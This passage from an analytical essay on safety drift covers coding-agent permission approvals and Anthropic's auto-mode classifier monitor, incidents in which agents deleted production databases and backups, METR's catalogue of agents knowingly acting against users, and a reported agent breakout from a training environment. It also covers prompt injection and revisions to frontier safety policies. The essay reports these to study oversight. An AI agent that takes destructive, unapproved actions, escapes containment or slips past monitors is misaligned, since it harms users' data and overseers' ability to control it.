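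Users accept nearly all the prompts that still appear. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, and by August it had risen to 97 per cent. Users may still be reading the prompts, since a careful user would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read those. But a developer may reject a plan merely because another design is better, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

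### Do interruptions make up for fewer approvals?

Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

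There is a good case for this interpretation. A developer who notices after a minute that the agent has misunderstood the task may do more good than one who approves forty harmless commands. It is also not drift to give more freedom to a tool that has become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

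But people interrupt mainly to keep the work on course. The most common reason in Anthropic's data was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use various coding agents. Of these, 65 per cent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

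A user who interrupts an agent, rather than approving each action in advance, often does so after the action has begun, when a deletion may already be complete. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible. For most work, catching a mistake a minute late is therefore good enough, and watching for trouble may well be better supervision than clicking through approval prompts. It is worse for the irreversible actions, of which there were about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million.

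### How attention fades

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment on whether people read the prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

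The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose data is at risk, and they may have assumed nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. The drop within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were low throughout. The drop could partly reflect which testers stayed long enough to see 50 prompts, but it fits earlier research.

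Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it usually works. In a review of research on complacency, Wu and colleagues report that people watch automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and that they pay less attention to warnings that are repeated. Both conditions apply to a developer who answers email while a coding agent repeatedly asks for approval.

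An invented example shows why it can seem reasonable to skip reading the prompts. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, and reading one properly takes 15 seconds. Reading them all takes 25 minutes a day and catches, on average, one dangerous command every 20 working days, or about one for every eight hours of reading. The developer notices the lost time every day but could skip the reading for weeks without consequence, which is an example of Rasmussen's gradient towards less effort.

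The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about approving its actions. Overall, 64 per cent of the developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code does not replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished program.

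Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Dillon and Tinsley's participants likewise took more risks after reading about near misses, but the survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness. Its respondents were volunteers describing their own habits at one point in time, so the results show that lax approval is common but not whether it has become more common.

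### How an agent deleted a course platform

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On 26 February 2026 Claude Code deleted the database behind its courses, the surrounding servers and the automatic backups. Grigorev published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

He was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a "state file", and its "destroy" command deletes everything recorded there. The accident developed as follows:

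1. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform that evening, the program had no record of the existing resources and began creating them again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
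4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed to finish the job with the destroy command, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually. He thought that was logical and let it proceed.

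The platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev could not find a usable backup and paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS costs. Amazon's staff found a copy that he could not see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion.

Several protections had already gone or had never existed:

| Protection | On the night | Afterwards |
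|---|---|---|
| Separate projects | New site shared the course platform's setup | Grigorev was considering separate AWS accounts for the new site's development and live versions |
| Accurate record of resources | State file on one old computer | State file in shared cloud storage |
| Human control of commands | Agent created and deleted resources itself | Grigorev reviews every plan and runs the commands |
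| Barrier to deletion | Too weak to stop one command | Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS |
| Backups | Deleted with the database; recovery never fully tested | Independent copies, and a test restoration every night |

Grigorev supervised the agent much as Anthropic says experienced users do. He let it work and interrupted when he noticed an odd result, which prevented further trouble the first time. The second time, the agent's explanation sounded right. A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because he would have seen the same command and held the same false belief about what it would delete. In Leveson's terms, he could stop the process but had an inaccurate model of its state. A list of the resources Terraform was about to delete would have corrected that model, but his timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's own request for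 confirmation.

Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which introduces a later interview with him, describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". This description is fair, except that he made one of the decisions against advice. But the decisive steps took about an hour, and his account doesn't show that he had grown less careful over the previous months, so the case is better evidence of how missing protections combine than of drift in supervision.

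### Is the industry normalising untrustworthy output?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to the AI industry. The programmer Simon Willison quotes and discusses his essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger starts from the unreliability of language models. They do not consistently follow instructions, and an attacker can redirect them by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model reads (prompt injection). Companies nevertheless let the models' output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so companies relax their guard or drop human review because "it worked last time". They come to treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

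Willison shared the worry and asked whether anyone would care before prompt injection had caused real economic harm in a case that made headlines.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the same request deleted the backups stored with it. He blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that he complained that the cloud provider had not asked for confirmation and that the agent could use an access token with very broad permissions. The disruption lasted 30 hours, but the data has since been restored, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

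Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data. In October, an unsupervised agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products and has an interest in a high number.

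These incidents support Rehberger's general claim that people let unreliable output trigger consequential actions. They don't answer Willison's question, because the reported causes are agents' mistakes and weak protections, not prompt injection. They also don't show that standards have fallen. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in April 2026, so the number of accidents could have nearly doubled without users supervising agents any less carefully. The growth of broad allow rules is better evidence that standards have shifted, because each rule removes a check that the user was previously asked to make.

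Rehberger's comparison with NASA also needs qualifying, because NASA's engineers formally reviewed each piece of damage before accepting it. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" usually reviews nothing, so this behaviour is closer to Snook's practical drift.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The cases come mostly from METR's own tests and companies' public reports. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, though it can't rule out worse ones that nobody reported. However, only 20 per cent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

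### Replacing the user's approval

Anthropic responded to the high approval rates with auto mode, in which a classifier built on a Claude model, rather than the user, decides whether each potentially harmful action matches what the user asked for. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Grigorev did see the agent's explanation and found it convincing.

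The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the systems may flag different kinds of sessions in each.

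Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. That is about 5 per cent, well below their overall rate of 13.6 per cent, presumably because some commands looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier.

The classifier did worse in earlier tests, missing 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something as consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it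 still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A checker built on the same kind of model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this as a formula for the chance that an error gets past both:

P(escape) = P(error) × P(miss) + covariance

If the checker's failures are unrelated to the agent's, the covariance is zero and the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. The covariance is positive if the checker tends to fail in the same situations as the agent. Ghanem proposes measuring this tendency by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere, so that a ratio of 1 would mean independence. Anthropic's figures give 17 ÷ 11, or about 1.5. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic changed the classifier between the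 two tests and the tests used different kinds of commands.

Anthropic mainly compared auto mode with what users actually do, rather than with the careful review that permission prompts were meant to produce. This is the right comparison for most users, who were not reviewing every prompt carefully and probably could not. The danger is that whatever replaces this weak human check will always be judged against it.

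People may also use up the safety gain, as Rasmussen expected with better equipment. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work unattended for hours. In the experiment, the testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. At that rate, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as manual approval does now. That is a wide margin, but the number of attempts could grow quickly if people run several agents overnight.

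An agent that adapts to its user could weaken supervision in another way. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype that learns how often to ask for help from a developer's approvals, rejections and corrections. This could remove many pointless prompts. But if the developer has been approving commands without reading them, the agent would treat those approvals as signs of trust and ask even less often.

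### Unapproved AI use in infrastructure

Supervision can also weaken because an organisation does not know that its staff are using AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq et al., 2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 senior staff from 27 energy, water and communications organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at all but one organisation described staff using AI tools without approval, and one estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people did so. The users included administrators with special access to computer systems, and staff kept using unapproved tools after employers had provided approved ones.

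These are tightly regulated businesses whose operators must be able to show how they control risk. If an engineer drafts a technical report with an unapproved chatbot, the company may have no record of what data left the company or which parts a person checked. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the result "assurance erosion". The company's documents can still show full compliance, even though people no longer work the way the documents describe. Similarly, the commander in northern Iraq believed the AWACS crews were still following a tracking procedure that they had abandoned.

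The interviewers found no major incidents and no sign that staff were using unapproved agents or applying AI to safety-critical tasks. That limits the immediate danger, because a person still has to act on a chatbot's answer. But the interviewees were senior managers, who can't see most of this behaviour, so their accounts can't establish how common unapproved use is or rule out riskier uses. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively, but its managers would still find it hard to know what employees did on their own phones.

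## AI developers' safety policies: rules that can be revised

Employees who use unapproved chatbots work around their company's rules, but the companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules and can change them. A frontier safety policy is a developer's public statement of which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

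### Why developers make them revisable

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

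A developer writing such a policy has to plan for models that don't exist yet. When Anthropic wrote its first version, language models were essentially chat programs. By the time Anthropic (2026) explained its latest rewrite, they could browse the web, run code and use computers. Tests also go out of date. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones kept changing. Instead, it required an argument that each model was far enough from the danger thresholds. A policy that nobody could revise would keep requiring obsolete tests and leave out dangers discovered later.

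The policy has also constrained Anthropic in practice. The company activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and says it applies the relevant safeguards even when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Longer studies have been inconclusive, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

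### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) eight times by July 2026, and it still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. No regulator has to agree to the changes, whereas the FAA had to approve or accept Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals. Anthropic does publish a list of changes with each version and keeps the old versions online.

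These are some of the commitments it relaxed:

| Earlier commitment | Change | Reason given | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models fully at least every three months | October 2024: every six months | Short deadlines led to rushed tests | After Anthropic had missed a deadline by three days |
| Test with a sixfold buffer, to allow for further scaling | October 2024: informal estimates | The science of testing could not support a precise buffer | After tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer |
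| Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | March 2025: dropped | Dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in levels | About two months before ASL-3 safeguards took effect |
| Under ASL-3, protect models against theft by all insiders except the most sophisticated ones working for a state | May 2025: all sophisticated insiders excluded | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats don't depend on theft | The month ASL-3 safeguards took effect |
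| Do not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | February 2026: no longer promised regardless of what rivals do | One company stopping alone could leave less careful ones in the lead | Before models reached the higher safety levels |
| Give all staff with regular clearance the complete risk reports | July 2026: at least 200 employees; the others get lightly redacted copies | Some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | While the rule was in force |

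The first row looks worst out of context, since Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by allowing itself three more months between tests. But Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse and judged that it had posed minimal risk. A thorough test twice a year may well reveal more than a hurried one every quarter, although a dangerous capability can go unnoticed for longer.

Other revisions added requirements. In 2024 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could speed up AI research, and in 2025 it added one for models that could help states with weapons programmes. Since February 2026 it has had to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of these reports and to veto the choice of reviewers. It also publishes safety goals with target dates. According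 to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was an internal method that worked at least as well as its public bounty programme at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. It met this goal in October, almost three months early. Most of the 2026 additions require Anthropic to disclose and explain its decisions, and few require it to stop.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It had described the earlier version as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models until safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic gave three reasons: its test results were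 too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. For the last reason, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. It also changed the policy before the stricter rules applied. Two weeks earlier, however, it had reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it concluded that the model had not. So the company already had evidence that the stricter rules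 might soon apply when it weakened its central promise.

How much of that promise still applies depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay further development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If an equally advanced competitor is careless, the commercial pressure to continue would be greatest, but Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

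Anthropic revised the definition of that threshold in both April and July. Under the July wording, AI tools could make research dramatically faster without crossing the threshold, provided other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace doesn't qualify. This reasoning is coherent, but changing the definition also changes when Anthropic must delay a model and when it must get an outside review.

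### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has revised its policy less often. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, is the second version, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company said the revision brought a "sharper focus" on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

OpenAI's old policy barred it from releasing a model that presented more than "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy allows it to release a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This change may be smaller than it sounds, because a highly capable model with good safeguards might be no more dangerous than the old limit allowed. That depends on how OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

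OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasive ability. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in this category, so under the old policy one more step up would have blocked a release. OpenAI said it would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitor how people used them. This may prevent election abuses better than a laboratory test, but a rise in persuasive ability no longer automatically triggers a response. In the same revision, OpenAI added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their capabilities.

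Under the most disputed change, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that before relaxing a requirement it would confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

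The argument for such a clause is that holding back achieves little once a capability is available elsewhere. This is reasonable for some dangers. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little. It is much weaker for accidents. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does so is:

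1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 per cent

The second release nearly doubles the danger, no matter how reckless the first was. If several developers adopted such clauses, one careless release could let them all relax their rules, each citing the others. The condition that OpenAI stay safer than its rival limits how far it can relax its rules, but also makes the least careful developer the point of comparison.

### Learning or erosion?

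Anthropic describes its revisions as learning. It calls the policy a "living document", and after the first year it concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". GovAI, an AI policy research institute, partly agrees in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, because it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. It also worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

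Critics of OpenAI's revision were harsher. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not specify how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. It would not cover a new kind of danger until OpenAI had identified a plausible way for that danger to cause severe harm.

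What led to each loosening of a policy is better evidence for deciding between these readings than a count of how often revisions loosen or tighten it. The count can mislead because a company that deliberately starts with strict rules will mostly loosen them as it learns, and because a dozen new reporting duties don't make up for the loss of one promise to stop. A company that is learning should loosen a rule after finding evidence that the danger is smaller or that another safeguard works as well, whereas a company whose policy is eroding loosens a rule because it has become hard or expensive to follow.

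Some of Anthropic's changes at least partly pass this test. It excluded sophisticated insiders because it thought they added little to the risk, and it downgraded an early threshold for models that could copy themselves because it no longer thought such models needed ASL-3 safeguards. These are arguments about danger, although the published log contains little evidence for them. Anthropic relaxed the sixfold buffer because the buffer could not be measured, which leaves the danger as uncertain as before. The February 2026 rewrite fails the test because Anthropic's reasons were competition, politics and feasibility, and it did not claim that catastrophic risk had fallen. OpenAI dropped its persuasion tests when its models were scoring higher on them.

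By this test the most important commitments have eroded, even if Anthropic was right that it could not have kept its old commitment. The companies have been more open about the changes than NASA was about its waivers. Anyone can compare Anthropic's current policy with the 2023 original, whereas NASA's engineers had gradually stopped using their original standard. Changing a rule just before it takes effect does not prove bad faith, since that is also when a company has most reason to study the rule closely.

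### The 2026 proposals for limits that move

In late November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where it stood, but that shared safety measures were more urgent.

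Perplexity comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below the limit.

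On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out a broader version in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises its two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing a limit. The post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As a precedent, Altman and Brockman could cite OpenAI's decision in September to halt work on its strongest models for a time after one of its agents broke out of a closed training environment.

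Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity makes a poor limit on its own because it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Developers held back in the first stage would therefore have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after the first stage but scored 127 and 149 for capability, so a limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would hardly have held back o3.

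A fixed perplexity limit would thus loosen without anyone changing it. Ivanov measured how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best models gained 20 points a year, models held at the limit would still gain about 10. Safeguards that were adequate when developers agreed on the limit would soon face much stronger models. Alaska Airlines had a similar problem when it set its maintenance intervals in months while its aircraft flew more hours each month. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, and a limit might push those companies to improve the later stages even faster.

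Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model built without the letter "Z". Presumably it would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think the proposal would do some good, because a number is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

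Anthropic has tried a limit based on time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a complete halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but calls for laws that would slow AI's improvement of itself. He promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay could grow, so the limit is meant to tighten. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers six more generations of models before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, over which the initial 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. Anthropic separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according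 to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

To keep agreed limits from drifting, developers would have to test the finished model as well as the model after its first stage of training. As the later stages improved, they would have to lower the capability allowed after the first. They would also have to say in advance what evidence justifies raising a limit. Altman wrote that limits can rise "as confidence in safety measures increases", but confidence also rises when nothing goes wrong for a while, as it did at NASA after 24 safe flights. Pachocki's wording is safer because it requires a concrete milestone. For monitoring, the milestone could be detecting a minimum share of deliberately planted misbehaviour in tests on the new model rather than its predecessor.

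Each request to raise a limit should include a comparison with the original limit, so that the total effect of many small increases is clear. A rival's progress should not count as evidence of safety. A higher limit should not apply to a model that a company has already begun training, because by then the company has spent money that it can recover only if the higher limit is approved. Someone who does not profit from the model must also have the power to refuse the request, under a law, a licence or a contract between the companies.

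## What the cases share and where they differ

Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their safety policies in public, while no known record explains several of Alaska Airlines' longer maintenance intervals. Despite such differences, the cases have a good deal in common:

| Case | What people relaxed | Who gained | What hid the lost margin | How long it took | Warning | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
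| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | Checks on the bow doors | Ferry company, through faster departures | Earlier open-door sailings that ended safely | Unknown | Five such sailings; requests for indicator lights | Yes, cheaply |
| *Challenger* | Limit on damage to the seals | NASA, which kept flying | Safe returns; a calculated margin | 4 years | Damage found after flights | Only by redesigning the joint |
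| *Columbia* | Response to falling foam | NASA, which kept flying | Safe returns | About 20 years | Foam loss on earlier flights | Repeated repairs had failed |
| Flight 261 | Greasing and inspection intervals | Airline | Approval of each step by comparison with the last | 11 years | Manufacturer's letter in 1991; wear at the limit in 1997 | Yes |
| Black Hawks | Tracking and separation of aircraft | Helicopter crews and controllers | Units that rarely affected one another | About 3 years | Helicopter pilots' complaints six months earlier | Yes, if all the units changed together |
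| 737 MAX | Limits on MCAS | Boeing | Hazard analysis from 2012 | One decision in 2016 | A slow test pilot; an engineer's question | Yes, but the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months |
| Hospital pharmacy | Spare time | Hospital | The pharmacist's skill | Unknown | A minor error | Yes, with more staff or fewer bookings |
| GPT-4o update | Training signal that limited flattery | OpenAI, through user approval | Tests that counted the same approval | One update | Testers' unease | Yes, in about a day |
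| Agents with memory | Refusal of harmful requests | Users, through better results | Updates chosen for success alone | A few rounds of tasks | Safety tests, where somebody ran them | Yes, by deleting the memory |
| Coding agents | Approval of each action | Developers | Commands that were nearly all harmless | Months | Approval records | The settings, yes; the damage, not always |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic, which can keep up with rivals | Little, since Anthropic published the changes | 2½ years | Published versions | Yes, at a commercial cost |

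### The common mechanism

In the typical case, a change saves time or money immediately and nothing goes wrong, so people judge the next change against the new arrangement. This moving reference point distinguishes drift from a series of separate decisions, some of them bad. The shuttle's seals and Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals fit this pattern best, because reviewers in both cases compared each step with the last.

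Other cases fit the pattern badly. The expansion of MCAS and the GPT-4o update were single steps. Nothing in the *Herald*'s history shows that its crews had once checked the doors more carefully, so the company may have been careless all along. At the pharmacy, rising demand, rather than the pharmacist's adaptations, shrank the margin. Nobody can yet tell whether Anthropic's revisions have brought an accident closer.

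People can drift into unsafe practices without any conflict of interest. In most of the fatal cases, the organisation gained and its passengers or crew bore the risk. But the helicopter crews benefited from flying early into the no-fly zone and also died there, and a developer who stops reading permission prompts puts his own data at risk.

Most of the changes were also technically easy to reverse. Alaska Airlines could have inspected its jackscrews sooner. The obstacle was that someone would have had to make a visible sacrifice to remove a danger that nobody had yet seen cause harm.

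### How long rising risk can stay hidden

An invented example shows how weak the evidence from safe operation can be. Suppose the risk of an accident starts at 1 in 100,000 per operation and doubles after every 1,000 operations:

| Operations | Risk per operation | Chance of an accident in this period | Chance of a clean record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2% | 97% |
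| 2,001–3,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 4% | 93% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 8 in 100,000 | 8% | 86% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 16 in 100,000 | 15% | 73% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 32 in 100,000 | 27% | 53% |

By the fifth period the risk is sixteen times what it was at the start. The expected number of accidents over all five periods is:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) ÷ 100,000 = 0.31

The chance of no accident is therefore about e^−0.31, or 73 per cent. If the risk had never risen, the chance would have been 95 per cent. A clean record is only about 1.3 times as likely without drift as with it. A manager who began by thinking the two equally likely should still put the probability of drift at about 44 per cent after 5,000 operations without an accident. If the operation is in fact drifting, the chance of an accident in the next 1,000 operations is 27 per cent, despite the clean record.

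The doubling is an assumption, as nobody has measured such a rate in a real organisation. A slower rise would be even harder to detect from accidents alone.

### Simulating Rasmussen's model

In 2021 J. Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears, who also co-wrote the pharmacy study, turned Rasmussen's picture of three boundaries into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation of quantities that affect one another through feedback loops. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and extends it to shipping companies.

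Morrison and Wears simplified the picture to one vertical axis, on which higher means safer, and merged the economic and workload boundaries into a single efficiency boundary. Efficiency pressure pushes the operating point down this axis, and safety pressure pushes it up when it nears the marginal boundary, the limit that the organisation sets for itself. The point also makes temporary excursions towards danger. On their own, the efficiency and safety pressures would balance and hold the operation roughly steady.

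Two further self-reinforcing loops make the operating point drift. In the first, the marginal boundary moves down whenever an excursion crosses it without an accident. The operating point is then further from the boundary, so safety pressure weakens and the next excursion can go deeper. In the second, the efficiency boundary adapts. When the organisation gets by at a lower level without an accident, it comes to expect that level of efficiency, and the pressure to save increases. The simulations reproduced the pattern that Cook and Rasmussen had called "flirting with the margin".

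Nizar and colleagues separated workload from efficiency again, because a shipping company's managers work ashore and its crews at sea. When managers press for savings, the crew's workload rises, and the crew takes shortcuts that it may not report. The researchers ran 100 simulations in which managers could not see these shortcuts and 100 in which they could. Over ten simulated years, the first set averaged 8.6 accidents and the second 5.0. Accidents also became more frequent with time. When managers could not see the shortcuts, accidents averaged 0.4 a year in one-year runs and nearly 0.9 a year in ten-year runs.

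A second simulation adds a regulator. *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission* sets out its equations and 43 parameters. Unless a disaster or a whistleblower intervenes, the risk that people perceive follows the rate of common failures after a delay:

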